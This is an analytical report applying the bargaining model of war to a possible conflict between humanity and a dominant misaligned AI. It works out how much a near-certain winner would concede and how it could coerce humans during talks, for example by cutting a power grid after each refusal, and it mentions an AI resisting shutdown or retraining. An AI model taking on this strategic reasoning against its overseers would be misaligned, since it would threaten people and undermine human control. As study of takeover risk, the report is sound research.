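# The bargaining range between humans and a dominant AI when conflict costs the AI almost nothing

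## The bargaining model of war and its use for AI

The bargaining model of war, a theory from international relations, treats a conflict as a dispute over how to divide something, and fighting as a costly way to settle it. If each side knows that a fight will cost it something, some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting would. Political scientists use the model to study why states go to war anyway. In the last few years, several writers on artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether an AI system that wanted things humans do not want, and that could do humanity great harm, would attack or make a deal.

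A misaligned AI could have a conflict of interest with humans without bearing them any ill will. Humans use land, energy and computing hardware that the AI could put to its own purposes, and they would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it once they noticed what it was pursuing. The bargaining model starts from a conflict of interest like this one. But the prospect of a deal depends on what the two sides would lose by fighting, and an AI strong enough to win easily might lose very little.

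### Why war is a puzzle

The standard version of the model comes from the political scientist James Fearon. His *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that wars are wasteful in hindsight. Suppose two states fight over a province and end up with a border that gives one of them two thirds of it. If they had agreed on that border before fighting, each would have the same land and would still have the soldiers, money and bridges it lost in the war. This is true even if the losses were small, and even if the winner gained more than it lost. Unless a state enjoys fighting for its own sake, both sides had a reason to look for the deal first.

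Fearon argues that several familiar explanations of war fail because they leave out what stopped the parties from striking that deal. One is that states fight because no world government exists to prevent them. This explains why a state can use force, but not why it would choose force over a bargain that brings the same result with smaller losses. Another is that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, but a side with that expectation should still prefer a settlement that brings equal gains without the losses. Even a declining state's fear of a rising rival is not enough to explain war. The rival does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has a strong incentive to offer concessions, and the explanation has to show why it cannot offer enough.

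### The model

In the bargaining model, two sides divide a stake whose total size is set to 1. Fearon suggests thinking of the stake as territory, of which each side controls some proportion. The model treats war as a lottery in which one side wins the whole stake with some probability and the other side wins it otherwise. Both sides suffer losses from fighting, whoever wins.

Fearon illustrates this with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less than that. Any split that gives each person more than $30 is better than war for both. The bargaining range runs from $30 to $70, and its width of $40 equals the combined cost of fighting.

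Now put an AI on one side and humanity on the other. Let p be the probability that the AI wins, a the AI's cost of conflict as a fraction of what the stake is worth to it, and c the humans' cost, measured on the humans' own scale. Then fighting is worth the following:

- to the AI, p − a;
- to humans, 1 − p − c.

A settlement gives humans a share h and leaves the AI with 1 − h. The AI will accept if 1 − h is at least p − a, so h can be no larger than 1 − p + a. Humans will accept if h is at least 1 − p − c, or at least zero if that is negative. The bargaining range is the set of values of h between these two limits, which both sides like at least as well as fighting.

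In an ordinary case, with p = 0.6 and a = c = 0.1, the AI expects 0.5 from a war, so it would concede up to 0.5 of the stake. Humans expect 0.3 and would refuse anything less. The bargaining range for the human share therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.5, and a settlement at 0.4 would give each side 0.1 more than it expects from war.

This range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the two costs. If the AI were stronger, with p = 0.8 and the same costs, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.3, which is worse for the humans but just as wide. Much of the optimism about bargaining with AI rests on the range keeping its width when only the balance of power changes.

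### What the result depends on

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, none of which he considers especially strong. One is that p has a true value and both sides know this, even if their estimates differ. Optimism on both sides can keep them from seeing the bargaining range. If both people in the $100 example felt sure of winning, each would hold out for at least $80, and no split of the $100 would satisfy both. But Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. So if two fully rational parties disagree about p, at least one of them knows something the other does not.

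The model also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes a sure half of the stake at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Risk aversion makes a deal easier, and with enough of it on both sides, a bargaining range exists even when war has no costs. Suppose each side values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the stake is worth half as much as the whole. If the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning (p = 0.6) and war has no costs, war is worth 0.6 to the AI, the same as a sure share of 0.36. War is worth 0.4 to humans, the same as a sure share of 0.16. Both sides then prefer any human share between 0.16 and 0.64 to war. A risk-seeking party can eliminate this range, and Fearon compares a leader like that to a compulsive gambler. He doubts that many have existed (Hitler is his possible exception), since state leaders normally want to keep their territory and power.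 His reasoning is about human politicians, and applying it to an AI would need a separate argument.

Finally, the two sides must be able to divide the stake at any point. Some issues look indivisible, such as which prince would take the Spanish throne, the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon replies that side payments, links to other issues and the drawing of lots can in principle divide almost anything. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Energy, land and computing power look easier to divide than a throne.

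Fearon's choice of units matters as much for AI as any of these assumptions, because he measures costs relative to the value of winning. Two states that see little to gain from beating each other therefore have large costs in the model, even if neither would suffer much damage. An AI that would lose machinery worth 1 unit in a fight over a stake worth 10 units has a cost of a = 0.1. If the stake is worth 1,000 units to the AI, the same damage gives a = 0.001. So a conflict can cost an AI "almost nothing" either because humans can't do it much harm or because the harm, though great, is small relative to what the AI stands to win.

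If a range nearly always exists, wars between rational parties need some other cause, and Fearon identifies three candidates. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. The second is that the parties cannot commit to a settlement they both prefer to war, because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. The third is that the stake is indivisible, so the dispute can be resolved in only a few ways, none of which falls inside the range. Fearon finds the third logically sound but the least convincing.

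### The claim about AI

The case for expecting a settlement owes much to Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models. In April 2024 he took part in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which argues in part that a misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for a large range of goals. Barnett thought such an AI was more likely to compromise. He argued that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade, provided the parties are adequately informed and able to negotiate. He thought this was true of war in general and had little to do with the parties' values. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as if they had no goals in common, and rarely conclude that they will fight by default. Barnett thought these models hold despite an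 AI's power or alien goals, the reasons people tend to give for thinking AI is different.

Barnett also tests whether people's views are consistent. He asks whether genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, would wipe out ordinary humans or trade with them if they became far more powerful. Most people he has asked expect trade. When he asks why AI should be different, they usually answer that the engineered humans would share human values. He replies that standard models of war explain peace by the costs of war and the gains from trade, without relying on shared values.

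Barnett's claim is about likelihood. He accepted in the same discussion that a war between humans and AIs was plausible. He has also told a critic that, if AI transforms the economy this century, he puts the chance of misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 percent.

Barnett is right that the model does not depend on goodwill, since neither p − a nor 1 − p − c contains a term for it. The model's value as a guide to what to expect by default is more doubtful. One participant in the discussion pointed out that the simplest version predicts no wars between rational parties, yet wars occur, and economists have not agreed on which complication explains them. Barnett's confidence therefore depends on Fearon's three obstacles being mild between humans and AIs.

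Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the same model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, 2025) and finds little reason in it to expect peace. He thinks two of the obstacles to a bargain would be severe. Humans and AIs could easily disagree about p, because nobody has fought an AI before, AI capabilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. AI systems also keep getting stronger, which makes it hard for either side to trust a bargain. An exchange between Barnett and another writer, Wei Dai, partly inspired the paper.

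Goldstein's arithmetic differs slightly from Fearon's, which gives each side a separate cost of war. Goldstein assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the stake and the winner takes the rest, so the AI expects p(1 − d) and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, these come to 0.48 and 0.32, and the bargaining range for the human share runs from 0.32 to 0.52. In Fearon's terms, the AI's cost a is p times d, so it rises with the AI's chance of winning.

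Barnett and Goldstein both mostly treat humanity as one rational player and the AI as another. This is an old simplification in the field. Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and he knowingly sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm. A human government that expected to stay safe during the fighting would have a much smaller c than the people it represented.

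The AI side may be just as divided. Goldstein allows for a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union, corporation or government of differing AIs, and argues that one analysis covers them all. A reader of the forum introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither humans nor AIs seemed likely to act as a unified party. Goldstein answered that he needs only one AI, or several acting collectively, with enough power to compete with human states. Barnett doubts that a war would split cleanly into humans against AIs. If it did not, some AIs might fight on the human side, which would lower p and raise a. Another reader objected that nobody can negotiate with a hurricane, and the model does apply only to an AI that weighs its options and can make and understand an offer.

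### The case that Goldstein leaves out

Goldstein restricts his paper to AIs with "a human-level degree of power". Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and strategic models would be uninteresting for much stronger ones because, he writes, such models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". As the gap in power grows, the cost of conflict to the stronger side falls toward zero.

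In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs contract and property rights so that trade with humans is worth more to them than war. The preprint draws a similar boundary, sorting AI systems into low, moderate and high power and concentrating on the moderate ones. High-power systems could easily destroy humans. Salib and Goldstein write that conflict would be costless for an arbitrarily powerful AI, and that if the first AIs humans considered for rights were this powerful, granting or withholding them would make no difference.

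Salib and Goldstein think that few AI systems could ignore the costs of war. Such a system would need weapons that it could make at trivial cost, that left the world's resources intact, and that worked too fast for humans to destroy anything out of spite. They expect moderately powerful systems to predominate in the short and medium term. Limiting their argument to these systems is sensible for lawyers, since legal rights can do nothing about a system that has no use for them. But it leaves open what happens if a stronger system arrives later. Barnett does not limit his argument this way, and presents it as robust to differences in power.

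This report is about that excluded case, in which a dominant AI, meaning one AI or a group acting together that would almost certainly win, would lose almost nothing by fighting. The model still applies, because Fearon's result requires only that the costs be greater than zero. With p = 0.999 and a = 0.001, the AI would still rather settle than fight, as long as humans asked for less than two thousandths of the stake. The ant-hill comparison suggests that the model fails here, but people don't bargain with ants partly because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can.

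## The most an AI would concede as its costs fall

Even an AI that understands an offer will turn it down if it expects to get more by fighting. This limits what humans could get from a settlement. In the basic model, the limit depends only on the AI's chance of winning and its cost of conflict.

### The ceiling and the floor

The AI will accept a human share h only if the 1 − h left to it is at least the p − a it expects from a war. The ceiling on the human share is therefore

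1 − p + a.

The term 1 − p is the humans' chance of winning, and it is also the fraction of the stake the AI should expect to lose by going to war. The term a is the damage the AI avoids by staying at peace. With p = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the AI would concede at most 0.15 of the stake, with 0.1 coming from its risk of defeat and 0.05 from the damage it would suffer.

This formula does not include the humans' own losses. The risk that a war would kill everyone would not lead the AI to concede more unless it cared about humans or needed something from them.

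Those losses do lower the floor, the smallest share that humans would accept rather than fight. The floor is 1 − p − c, or zero once c reaches 1 − p. Against a dominant AI, even a small c can bring it to zero. With p = 0.99, humans would rather have nothing than fight if they would lose more in a war than a hundredth of what the stake is worth to them. The bargaining range for the human share then runs from zero to 1 − p + a.

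### Why the range is narrower than a + c

The textbook width of the range, a + c, can include impossible divisions. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, the slides for a lecture on the bargaining model, the most one side can get is its chance of winning plus the other side's cost, which can exceed 1. If an AI has p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, and humans have c = 0.5, the formula puts the AI's share anywhere from 0.98 to 1.49, a range 0.51 wide. But the AI cannot have more than the whole stake, so 0.49 of that width is impossible. The possible settlements give the AI between 0.98 and 1, which leaves humans at most 0.02. Humans might be willing to give up more than the whole stake to avoid a war, but if the stake is everything the two sides are dividing, they have nothing else to give.

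The usable width is a plus the smaller of c and 1 − p. When only the balance of power changes, the range therefore keeps its width only until the humans' floor reaches zero. With a = c = 0.1, the range is 0.2 wide at p = 0.6, at p = 0.8 and at p = 0.9, where the floor reaches zero. Beyond that point, every further gain in the AI's strength narrows the range. At p = 0.95 the human share can be anything from 0 to 0.15, and at p = 1 anything from 0 to 0.1.

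### What it takes for the human share to vanish

The table compares the ceiling with the textbook width, assuming human losses of c = 0.5. Losses this large bring the floor to zero in every row, so the usable width of the range equals the ceiling.

| Chance that the AI wins (p) | AI's cost of conflict (a) | Ceiling on the human share (1 − p + a) | Textbook width (a + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
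| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.5001 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Over the first four rows, the textbook width falls by about a sixth. The ceiling falls by a factor of more than 400. It is also only the most that humans could get, and how much of it they would get depends on how the two sides divide the range. (These are fractions, and a thousandth of a very large stake could still be a lot.)

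In the last row, war would do the AI no damage (a = 0), but the AI would still concede up to 0.3 of the stake because it has a 30 percent chance of losing everything. An AI that is certain to win (p = 1) but would suffer damage of a = 0.1 would concede up to a tenth of the stake to avoid that damage. The most an AI would concede therefore approaches zero only if its chance of losing, 1 − p, and the damage it would suffer, a, both approach zero.

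Goldstein rests the ant-hill comparison on the falling cost of conflict, but the most an AI would concede also depends on humans' chance of winning. In the fourth row, their one-in-a-thousand chance accounts for 0.001 of the 0.0011 ceiling, and the damage they could do accounts for the other 0.0001. If their chance were one in ten, the ceiling would be about 0.1, even though war would cost the AI almost nothing.

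*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches the same ceiling with a different model of when humans could stay at least as well off as they were before AI. The AI in this model turns resources into "goal output", meaning progress toward whatever it wants. If bargaining fails, it loses a fraction γ of the output it could get with all the resources. The model includes no chance that the AI is defeated, so it corresponds to p = 1, with γ in place of a. For an AI that needs nothing from humans, Mohseni proves that some settlement can leave humans better off than before AI if and only if the share they need for that is smaller than γ. The AI would accept any human share below γ and refuse any above it, as the formula implies when victory is certain.

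Mohseni also gives a reason to expect p and a to move together. Greater capability should make the AI more likely to win and should also lower γ, which compares the damage humans can do with everything the AI could produce. If that damage grows more slowly than the AI's output, γ falls toward zero. Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it from the model, and the assumption could fail if humans kept some means of doing harm that grew along with the AI. If it holds, an AI that kept improving would move down the first four rows of the table.

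### The limit case

Suppose the AI is certain to win and fighting costs it nothing, so p = 1 and a = 0. The ceiling and the floor are then both zero, and the only division in the range is total surrender, in which the AI takes the whole stake.

The AI gets 1 from this settlement and 1 from a war, so it is indifferent between them. Humans get 0 by surrendering and −c by fighting, so they would rather surrender. War still destroys c for no purpose, but the whole loss falls on humans. Only humans therefore gain from a deal, whereas in an ordinary dispute both sides do. The model does not determine whether the AI would settle or fight. That would depend on some small consideration the model leaves out, such as a mild preference for keeping humans around or the minor trouble of disarming them.

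This is consistent with Fearon's claim that a range always exists, because he assumes that both sides' costs are greater than zero. That assumption lets him pick a number ε that is greater than zero but less than either side's cost. He then considers every division that gives the stronger side a share between p − ε and p + ε, limited to shares from 0 to 1. Any of these divisions leaves each side at most ε below what its chance of winning is worth. War would cost each side more than ε, so both prefer the division.

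The proof still works when the AI is certain to win, as long as its cost is positive. Suppose p = 1, the AI's cost a is 0.001 and the humans' cost c is 0.5. Then ε could be 0.0009, and the interval would run from 0.9991 to 1. Every division in it gives the AI more than the 0.999 it expects from war, and gives humans more than the −0.5 they expect. If a = 0, ε would have to be both greater and less than zero, which is impossible. The proof therefore does not apply to that case, but this does not make the theorem false.

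In the proof, ε must be less than both costs, so the interval it establishes can be no wider than twice the AI's cost, however much humans would suffer. The theorem holds equally for a = 0.1 and a = 0.000000001. Inferring from it that humans would get a tolerable deal requires a further premise, that either 1 − p or a is reasonably large.

Mohseni argues that an AI with no need of humans and no cost of conflict has no reason to leave them any resources, because it loses output on every unit it leaves them. On this argument, it has no reason to do so even if, as is often supposed, humans are so cheap to keep in a rich economy that the AI would hardly notice the expense. No real AI would be exactly at this limit (p = 1 and a = 0). One close to it has a small reason to leave humans something, and the outcome depends on whether keeping them costs less than the most the AI would concede.

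### When war destroys part of the stake

Goldstein's version of the model, in which war destroys a fraction d of the stake, follows one that the political scientist Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applies to two states fighting over territory. The AI expects p(1 − d) from such a war, so the ceiling on the human share is

1 − p(1 − d).

If the AI is certain to win, the most it would concede is d, the amount the war would destroy. If it could seize the stake intact, d would be zero and it would concede nothing.

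The floor is different because humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d) from war, which can never be negative. The range therefore never has to be cut off at zero, and its width is d whatever the balance of power. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.05, it runs from 0.0095 to 0.0595. The width stays bounded because this version counts only damage to the stake, not human deaths, and humans who are almost sure to lose expect very little of the stake anyway. Leaving out deaths is a serious omission for a war that might wipe out humanity, although it affects only the floor.

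The AI's share can run from p(1 − d), its payoff from war, to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), which leaves humans with their own payoff from war. The human share therefore runs from (1 − p)(1 − d) to 1 − p(1 − d). Goldstein describes this range loosely, as a share between p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d), but those are the two sides' payoffs from war, not the two ends of either side's range. In his example, p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, so either side's share could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas the range as he describes it would shrink to a single point, 0.4.

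Goldstein's test for when disagreement about p leaves no bargaining range has a similar error. Taken literally, it would rule out a deal whenever the AI expected more than half the stake from a war, even if both sides agreed on the odds. In fact, the range disappears only when the two sides' expected payoffs from war add up to more than the whole stake. His argument that humans and AIs might disagree about the odds does not depend on this error, but a reader who applied his wording to a dominant AI would wrongly conclude that no bargain was possible.

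Powell's model also includes a status quo, so it can show how much humans might have to give up in a peaceful settlement. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it already holds. Suppose an AI controls a tenth of the stake, has a 0.9 chance of winning, and would destroy a tenth of the stake by fighting. It can expect 0.81 from war, so humans would have to hand over 0.71 of the stake to keep the peace, and would be left with 0.19. They should still agree, because they could expect only 0.09 from fighting. Powell shows that this holds however much the weaker side has to concede, provided that war is costly and both sides know the facts, so a peaceful settlement can transfer nearly everything to the AI.

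Powell finds this implication hard to reconcile with history. During 1939, Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims and less willing to satisfy them. A model in which full information always leads to a deal cannot explain that, and Powell argues that such a war needs another cause, such as one side's inability to commit to its promises. Humans might likewise refuse a settlement that the formula implies they should accept. If they insisted on a twentieth of the stake and the AI would concede at most a fiftieth, no division would satisfy both.

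### Attitudes to risk

All these ceilings assume a risk-neutral AI, which values a share of the stake in proportion to its size. Mohseni's fully independent AI is also risk-neutral, since its output rises in proportion to its resources. A risk-averse AI would concede more, because a settlement lets it avoid the risk of war.

Suppose again that the AI values a share at its square root. It will accept a settlement if √(1 − h) is at least p − a, so the most it would concede is 1 − (p − a)². With p = 0.99 and a = 0, this is 0.0199. A risk-neutral AI with the same p and a would concede at most 0.01, so risk aversion nearly doubles the most the AI would concede.

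A more risk-averse AI would concede more. Florida State University's lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* represent attitudes to risk by raising each side's share to a power. An exponent of one half gives the square root, 1 gives risk neutrality, and anything above 1 gives a taste for gambling. With an exponent of 0.1, an AI with a 0.99 chance of winning a costless war would concede almost a tenth of the stake. As a rule of thumb, when war is costless and the AI's chance of winning, p, is close to 1, the largest share it would concede is about (1 − p) divided by the exponent.

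An AI that is certain to win (p = 1) faces no gamble, so if war is also free it will concede nothing, however risk-averse it is. Risk aversion also makes no difference when the AI is sure of winning a fixed share of the stake. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that p can stand for either the chance of getting the whole resource or the proportion of it that a state ends up with. The two are equivalent for a risk-neutral side. But a risk-averse AI that knew a costless war would leave it with exactly 0.99 of the stake, and humans with the rest, would still concede at most 0.01. Humans benefit from the AI's risk aversion only if it sees a real chance of losing a great deal.

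Square-root values can still help humans when the AI is certain to win but war still has a cost. With p = 1 and a = 0.01, the ceiling is again 0.0199. Since victory is certain, the concession has nothing to do with risk. An AI with these values gets so little from the last two hundredths or so of the stake that it would give them up to avoid a cost equal to one hundredth of the value it places on the whole stake.

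A risk-seeking AI would concede less. If it valued a share x at x², the most it would concede is 1 − √(p − a). With p = 0.99 and a = 0, that is about 0.005, half the risk-neutral figure. In a more evenly matched example from Florida State University, p = 0.6 and a = c = 0.2 in the notation used here. When both sides are risk-neutral, the human share can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. With an exponent of 1.5 for both sides, the range shrinks to roughly 0.34 to 0.46, and with an exponent of 2, no share is acceptable to both.

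A dominant AI's taste for risk would not usually eliminate the bargaining range, because humans who would lose a great deal in a war would accept any share. In the example with p = 0.99, settlements giving humans a share between 0 and 0.005 would still be possible. The range would disappear only if war cost humans so little that they preferred their 1% chance of winning to the AI's best offer.

Even if the AI likes risk, the two sides could agree on a lottery. Powell argues that parties who like risk should still prefer a lottery with the same odds as war and none of its costs. An AI that would win a war with probability 0.99 could accept a lottery that gave it the whole stake with probability 0.99 and gave humans the whole stake with probability 0.01. If war would cost the AI something, it would accept slightly worse odds. The highest chance it would give humans is 1 − p + a, where p is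 its probability of winning a war and a is its cost of fighting one. The same formula gives the ceiling on the share humans could get for certain, but for the lottery it holds whatever the AI's attitude to risk.

Powell compares this kind of draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a court case only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. An AI that lost the draw would have to hand everything over to humans it could still defeat 99 times out of 100.

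## How humans and the AI would divide what remains

The bargaining range usually contains many possible divisions, and comparing them with war cannot show which one the two sides will choose. That depends on who makes the offers, whether an offer can be final, and what happens to each side while they bargain.

In the earlier example, where the AI has p = 0.9 and a = 0.05, the ceiling on the human share is 0.15. If war would cost humans at least 0.1 (c ≥ 0.1), the floor is zero, so humans could end up with anything from 0 to 0.15.

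### Final offers

If the AI makes a single offer that humans must accept or fight over, it will offer the floor, the least they would accept. In the example, the floor is zero. Humans hand over everything, and at c = 0.3 they are still 0.2 better off than if they had fought. If war would cost them only 0.02, the AI would have to offer 0.08.

If humans make the single offer instead, they can ask for the whole 0.15. That leaves the AI with 0.85, which is what it expects from war. To be sure the AI accepts, they could ask for slightly less. If a coin toss decided who made the offer, humans would get 0.075 on average.

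The right to make the final offer is therefore worth the whole bargaining range. But a side can't make its offer final just by saying so. Suppose humans demand 0.15 and the AI, instead of fighting, replies with an offer of 0.01. At c = 0.3, humans expect −0.2 from war, so they would lose 0.21 by fighting rather than accepting. Now suppose the AI demands everything and humans reply by asking for 0.01. The AI would lose 0.14 by fighting rather than accepting. Each side would do better to accept the other's reply than to fight, and each knows this about the other.

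The AI's threat is still more credible, and increasingly so as the AI grows stronger. With p = 0.99, a = 0.01 and c = 0.5, if the AI refused humans a share of 0.01 and went to war, it would be 0.01 worse off and humans 0.5 worse off. An AI might accept a loss that small to show that it keeps its word, or incur it by mistake. Humans would need a way to commit to their threat in advance, such as a negotiator with no authority to change the terms.

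### Nash's solution

Often neither side can make a final offer. The usual prediction for such cases comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 set out four conditions that a reasonable rule for dividing the gains from agreement should meet. The rule should leave no way to make one side better off without making the other worse off, and it should treat two sides in identical positions identically. The result should not depend on the units in which each side measures its payoff, and it should not change if a settlement the rule would not have selected becomes impossible. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

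If disagreement means war, a settlement that gives humans h is worth 1 − p + a − h more than war to the AI, and h − (1 − p − c) more than war to humans. When both sides value shares in proportion to their size, the product is largest where these two gains are equal. This gives

h = 1 − p + (a − c)/2,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The formula may look as if it compares human suffering with an AI's losses, but it doesn't, since each side's cost is a fraction of what the whole stake is worth to that side.

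In the example, when c = 0.1, humans get 0.075 and the AI keeps 0.925, which leaves each side 0.075 better off than in a war. When c = 0.3, the formula gives humans −0.025, so they get nothing and the AI takes the whole stake. Humans are still 0.2 better off than in a war, while the AI is only 0.15 better off. To make the gains equal, humans would have to give the AI another 0.025, which they do not have.

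Humans get nothing once c − a reaches 2(1 − p), a threshold that is small when the AI is dominant. With p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, their share falls to zero at c = 0.03, meaning that a war would cost them three hundredths of what the stake is worth to them. This happens even though the ceiling on their share is 0.02.

The side with more to lose gets less, because Nash's solution takes no account of need and the losses humans would suffer in a war make them willing to settle for little. Take the case of c = 0.3 again, and suppose the AI insists on everything while humans insist on 0.05. Compared with giving in, humans who hold out gain 0.05 if the AI gives in and lose 0.2 if there is a war, so holding out is worthwhile for them only if the chance of war is below 20 percent. The AI gains 0.05 if humans give in and loses 0.1 if there is a war, so holding out is worthwhile for it at any chance of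 war up to a third. Humans should therefore give way first.

Mohseni proves a more general version of this. In his model, with everything else held fixed, making conflict more costly for humans never raises their share, even when the AI depends on human labour.

Whether humans get exactly nothing at a high c depends on the bargaining rule. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule from Nash's, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A higher c still lowers the human share under this rule, but never quite to zero. In the example, humans get 0.075 at c = 0.1, the same as under Nash's solution, and 0.045 at c = 0.3, where Nash's solution gives them nothing.

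Humans might also value the first small part of the stake far more than the last, because a little food and land keeps people alive. Suppose the AI is certain to win, a = 0.01, and humans value a share at its square root. Under Nash's solution, humans then always get something, though not much. They get something because a small enough share adds proportionally more to the human gain than it takes from the AI's. If war would cost humans nothing (c = 0), they get a third of the ceiling, or about 0.0033. If it would cost them as much as the whole stake is worth to them (c = 1), they get about 0.000025, or a four-hundredth of the ceiling.

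### War as an outside option

All of these Nash calculations treat war as what happens when talks fail. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), the economists Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed that this fits a standoff in which every round of talks carries a risk that war breaks out whether or not anyone wants it, but not talks that go on until someone deliberately ends them. In the second case, war is an outside option, meaning something a party can leave the talks to take, and it affects the deal only if that party would otherwise get less than it would from war.

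In the model of alternating offers, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a stake, and each round of delay shrinks the value of whatever they agree on. If neither has an outside option and both are equally patient, they split the stake roughly in half. If the AI can respond to any human offer by going to war, which is worth 0.85 to it in the example, half is no longer enough. Humans must then offer 0.85, but they need not offer more.

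To see why, suppose each round of delay costs one percent and humans have just offered the AI 0.85. The AI has three possible responses:

- It can accept and get 0.85.
- It can go to war and get 0.85.
- It can refuse and make its own offer in the next round. Humans would then accept 0.1485, which is what 0.15 is worth to them after one more round of waiting. The AI would keep 0.8515, but after the delay this is worth only 0.843.

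So the AI may as well accept. It could not credibly threaten to fight unless humans offered 0.9, because it gains nothing by fighting when it has already been offered 0.85. Humans keep 0.15, the whole ceiling, regardless of c.

Powell reaches the same result for states in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), where the existing division of the stake stays in force while they negotiate. A dissatisfied state gets only its war payoff, as the AI did in the earlier example that left humans with 0.19.

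The table compares the human share under each procedure, with p = 0.9 and a = 0.05.

| Procedure | Humans would lose c = 0.1 in a war | Humans would lose c = 0.3 in a war |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes a final offer | 0 | 0 |
| Nash's solution, with war as the disagreement payoff | 0.075 | 0 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| A coin toss over who makes the final offer (average) | 0.075 | 0.075 |
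| Alternating offers, with war as an outside option | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Humans make a final offer | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Alternating offers can be as good for humans as making the final offer, but only under several conditions. One is that humans are not much less patient than the AI. Without any threat of war, the two sides divide the stake according to how quickly each loses from delay. If humans lose nine times as fast as the AI, the AI gets 0.9 of the stake through patience alone, which is more than the 0.85 it expects from war. Humans then get 0.1 instead of 0.15. An AI that does not age and can wait for decades might well have this advantage, but one that expected humans to retrain it soon, or rivals to overtake it, would be less patient than humans.

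The division also depends on when the AI can attack. In the example, it can go to war only after refusing a human offer. If it could also attack after humans refused one of its own offers, before they could make a counteroffer, its offers could work as ultimatums. The model would then no longer have a single outcome. Humans could get anything from almost nothing to the ceiling, depending on what each side expects of the other.

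### What people do in the laboratory

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the outside-option prediction on people, comparing it with the older practice of treating an outside option as a disagreement payoff in Nash's solution. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one of them can walk away with $6 while the other would get nothing. The older method splits the remaining $4 equally, so the first person gets $8. The outside-option model gives that person $6. If walking away were worth $4, the older method would give the first person $7, while the outside-option model would give about $5, as if the option did not exist. In the experiment, the outside-option model predicted what people did better than the older method.

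That result concerned formal bargaining. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2015) studied informal agreements between people who are honest but find it hard to resist temptation. It adapted each of the two predictions to this setting in two ways and tested the four resulting models against one another. A version of deal-me-out clearly performed best. Under deal-me-out, an outside option matters only if it beats the share a person would get without it. Both versions of splitting the difference did worse. This is some evidence that the deal-me-out principle also applies when no court can enforce an agreement, as would be the case for a settlement with a dominant AI.

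A dominant AI would be in a more lopsided position than most laboratory subjects, but Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) studied a somewhat similar situation. Their subjects earned their disagreement payoffs instead of being assigned them. About a quarter of the time, one person's disagreement payoff was more than half of the money, so that person would lose by accepting an equal split. Some pairs bargained freely, while others played a game in which each side names a demand. The subjects took less advantage of a strong position than theory predicts, as people in bargaining experiments tend to do.

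This should probably not reassure humans much. People in laboratory experiments tend to split things equally out of habit, and the bargaining model doesn't include such a habit for the AI. The outside-option experiments are more useful because they test strategic reasoning that doesn't depend on fairness. Even so, laboratory subjects can usually do no more to an opponent than waste time or walk away, while an AI might be able to do much more to humans during the talks.

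### Hurting humans while talks continue

In the alternating-offers model, humans keep the ceiling because the AI's only alternatives to a fair offer are to fight the whole war or to wait, which leaves both sides worse off. The AI gains a third alternative if it can hurt humans a little at a time without ending the talks, for example by shutting down a power grid after each refusal and then making another offer.

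Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, models war as part of the bargaining. Two states take turns making offers, and after every refusal each decides whether to fight for that round or leave the existing division in place. Slantchev deliberately makes the conditions favourable to peace: both sides know all the facts, fighting does only harm, and both like peace best. They may keep the existing division and never fight, but in other possible outcomes one side accepts less than it already has because the other would hurt it if it refused.

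Carrying out a threat like this hurts the side that makes it, but in Slantchev's model the threat is credible because backing down also carries a penalty. If the threatening side doesn't punish a refusal, it loses the better terms it was about to get, and both sides go back to the existing division. If it values the future enough, it would rather fight a round than lose those terms. The weaker side can see this in advance, so it gives in without fighting.

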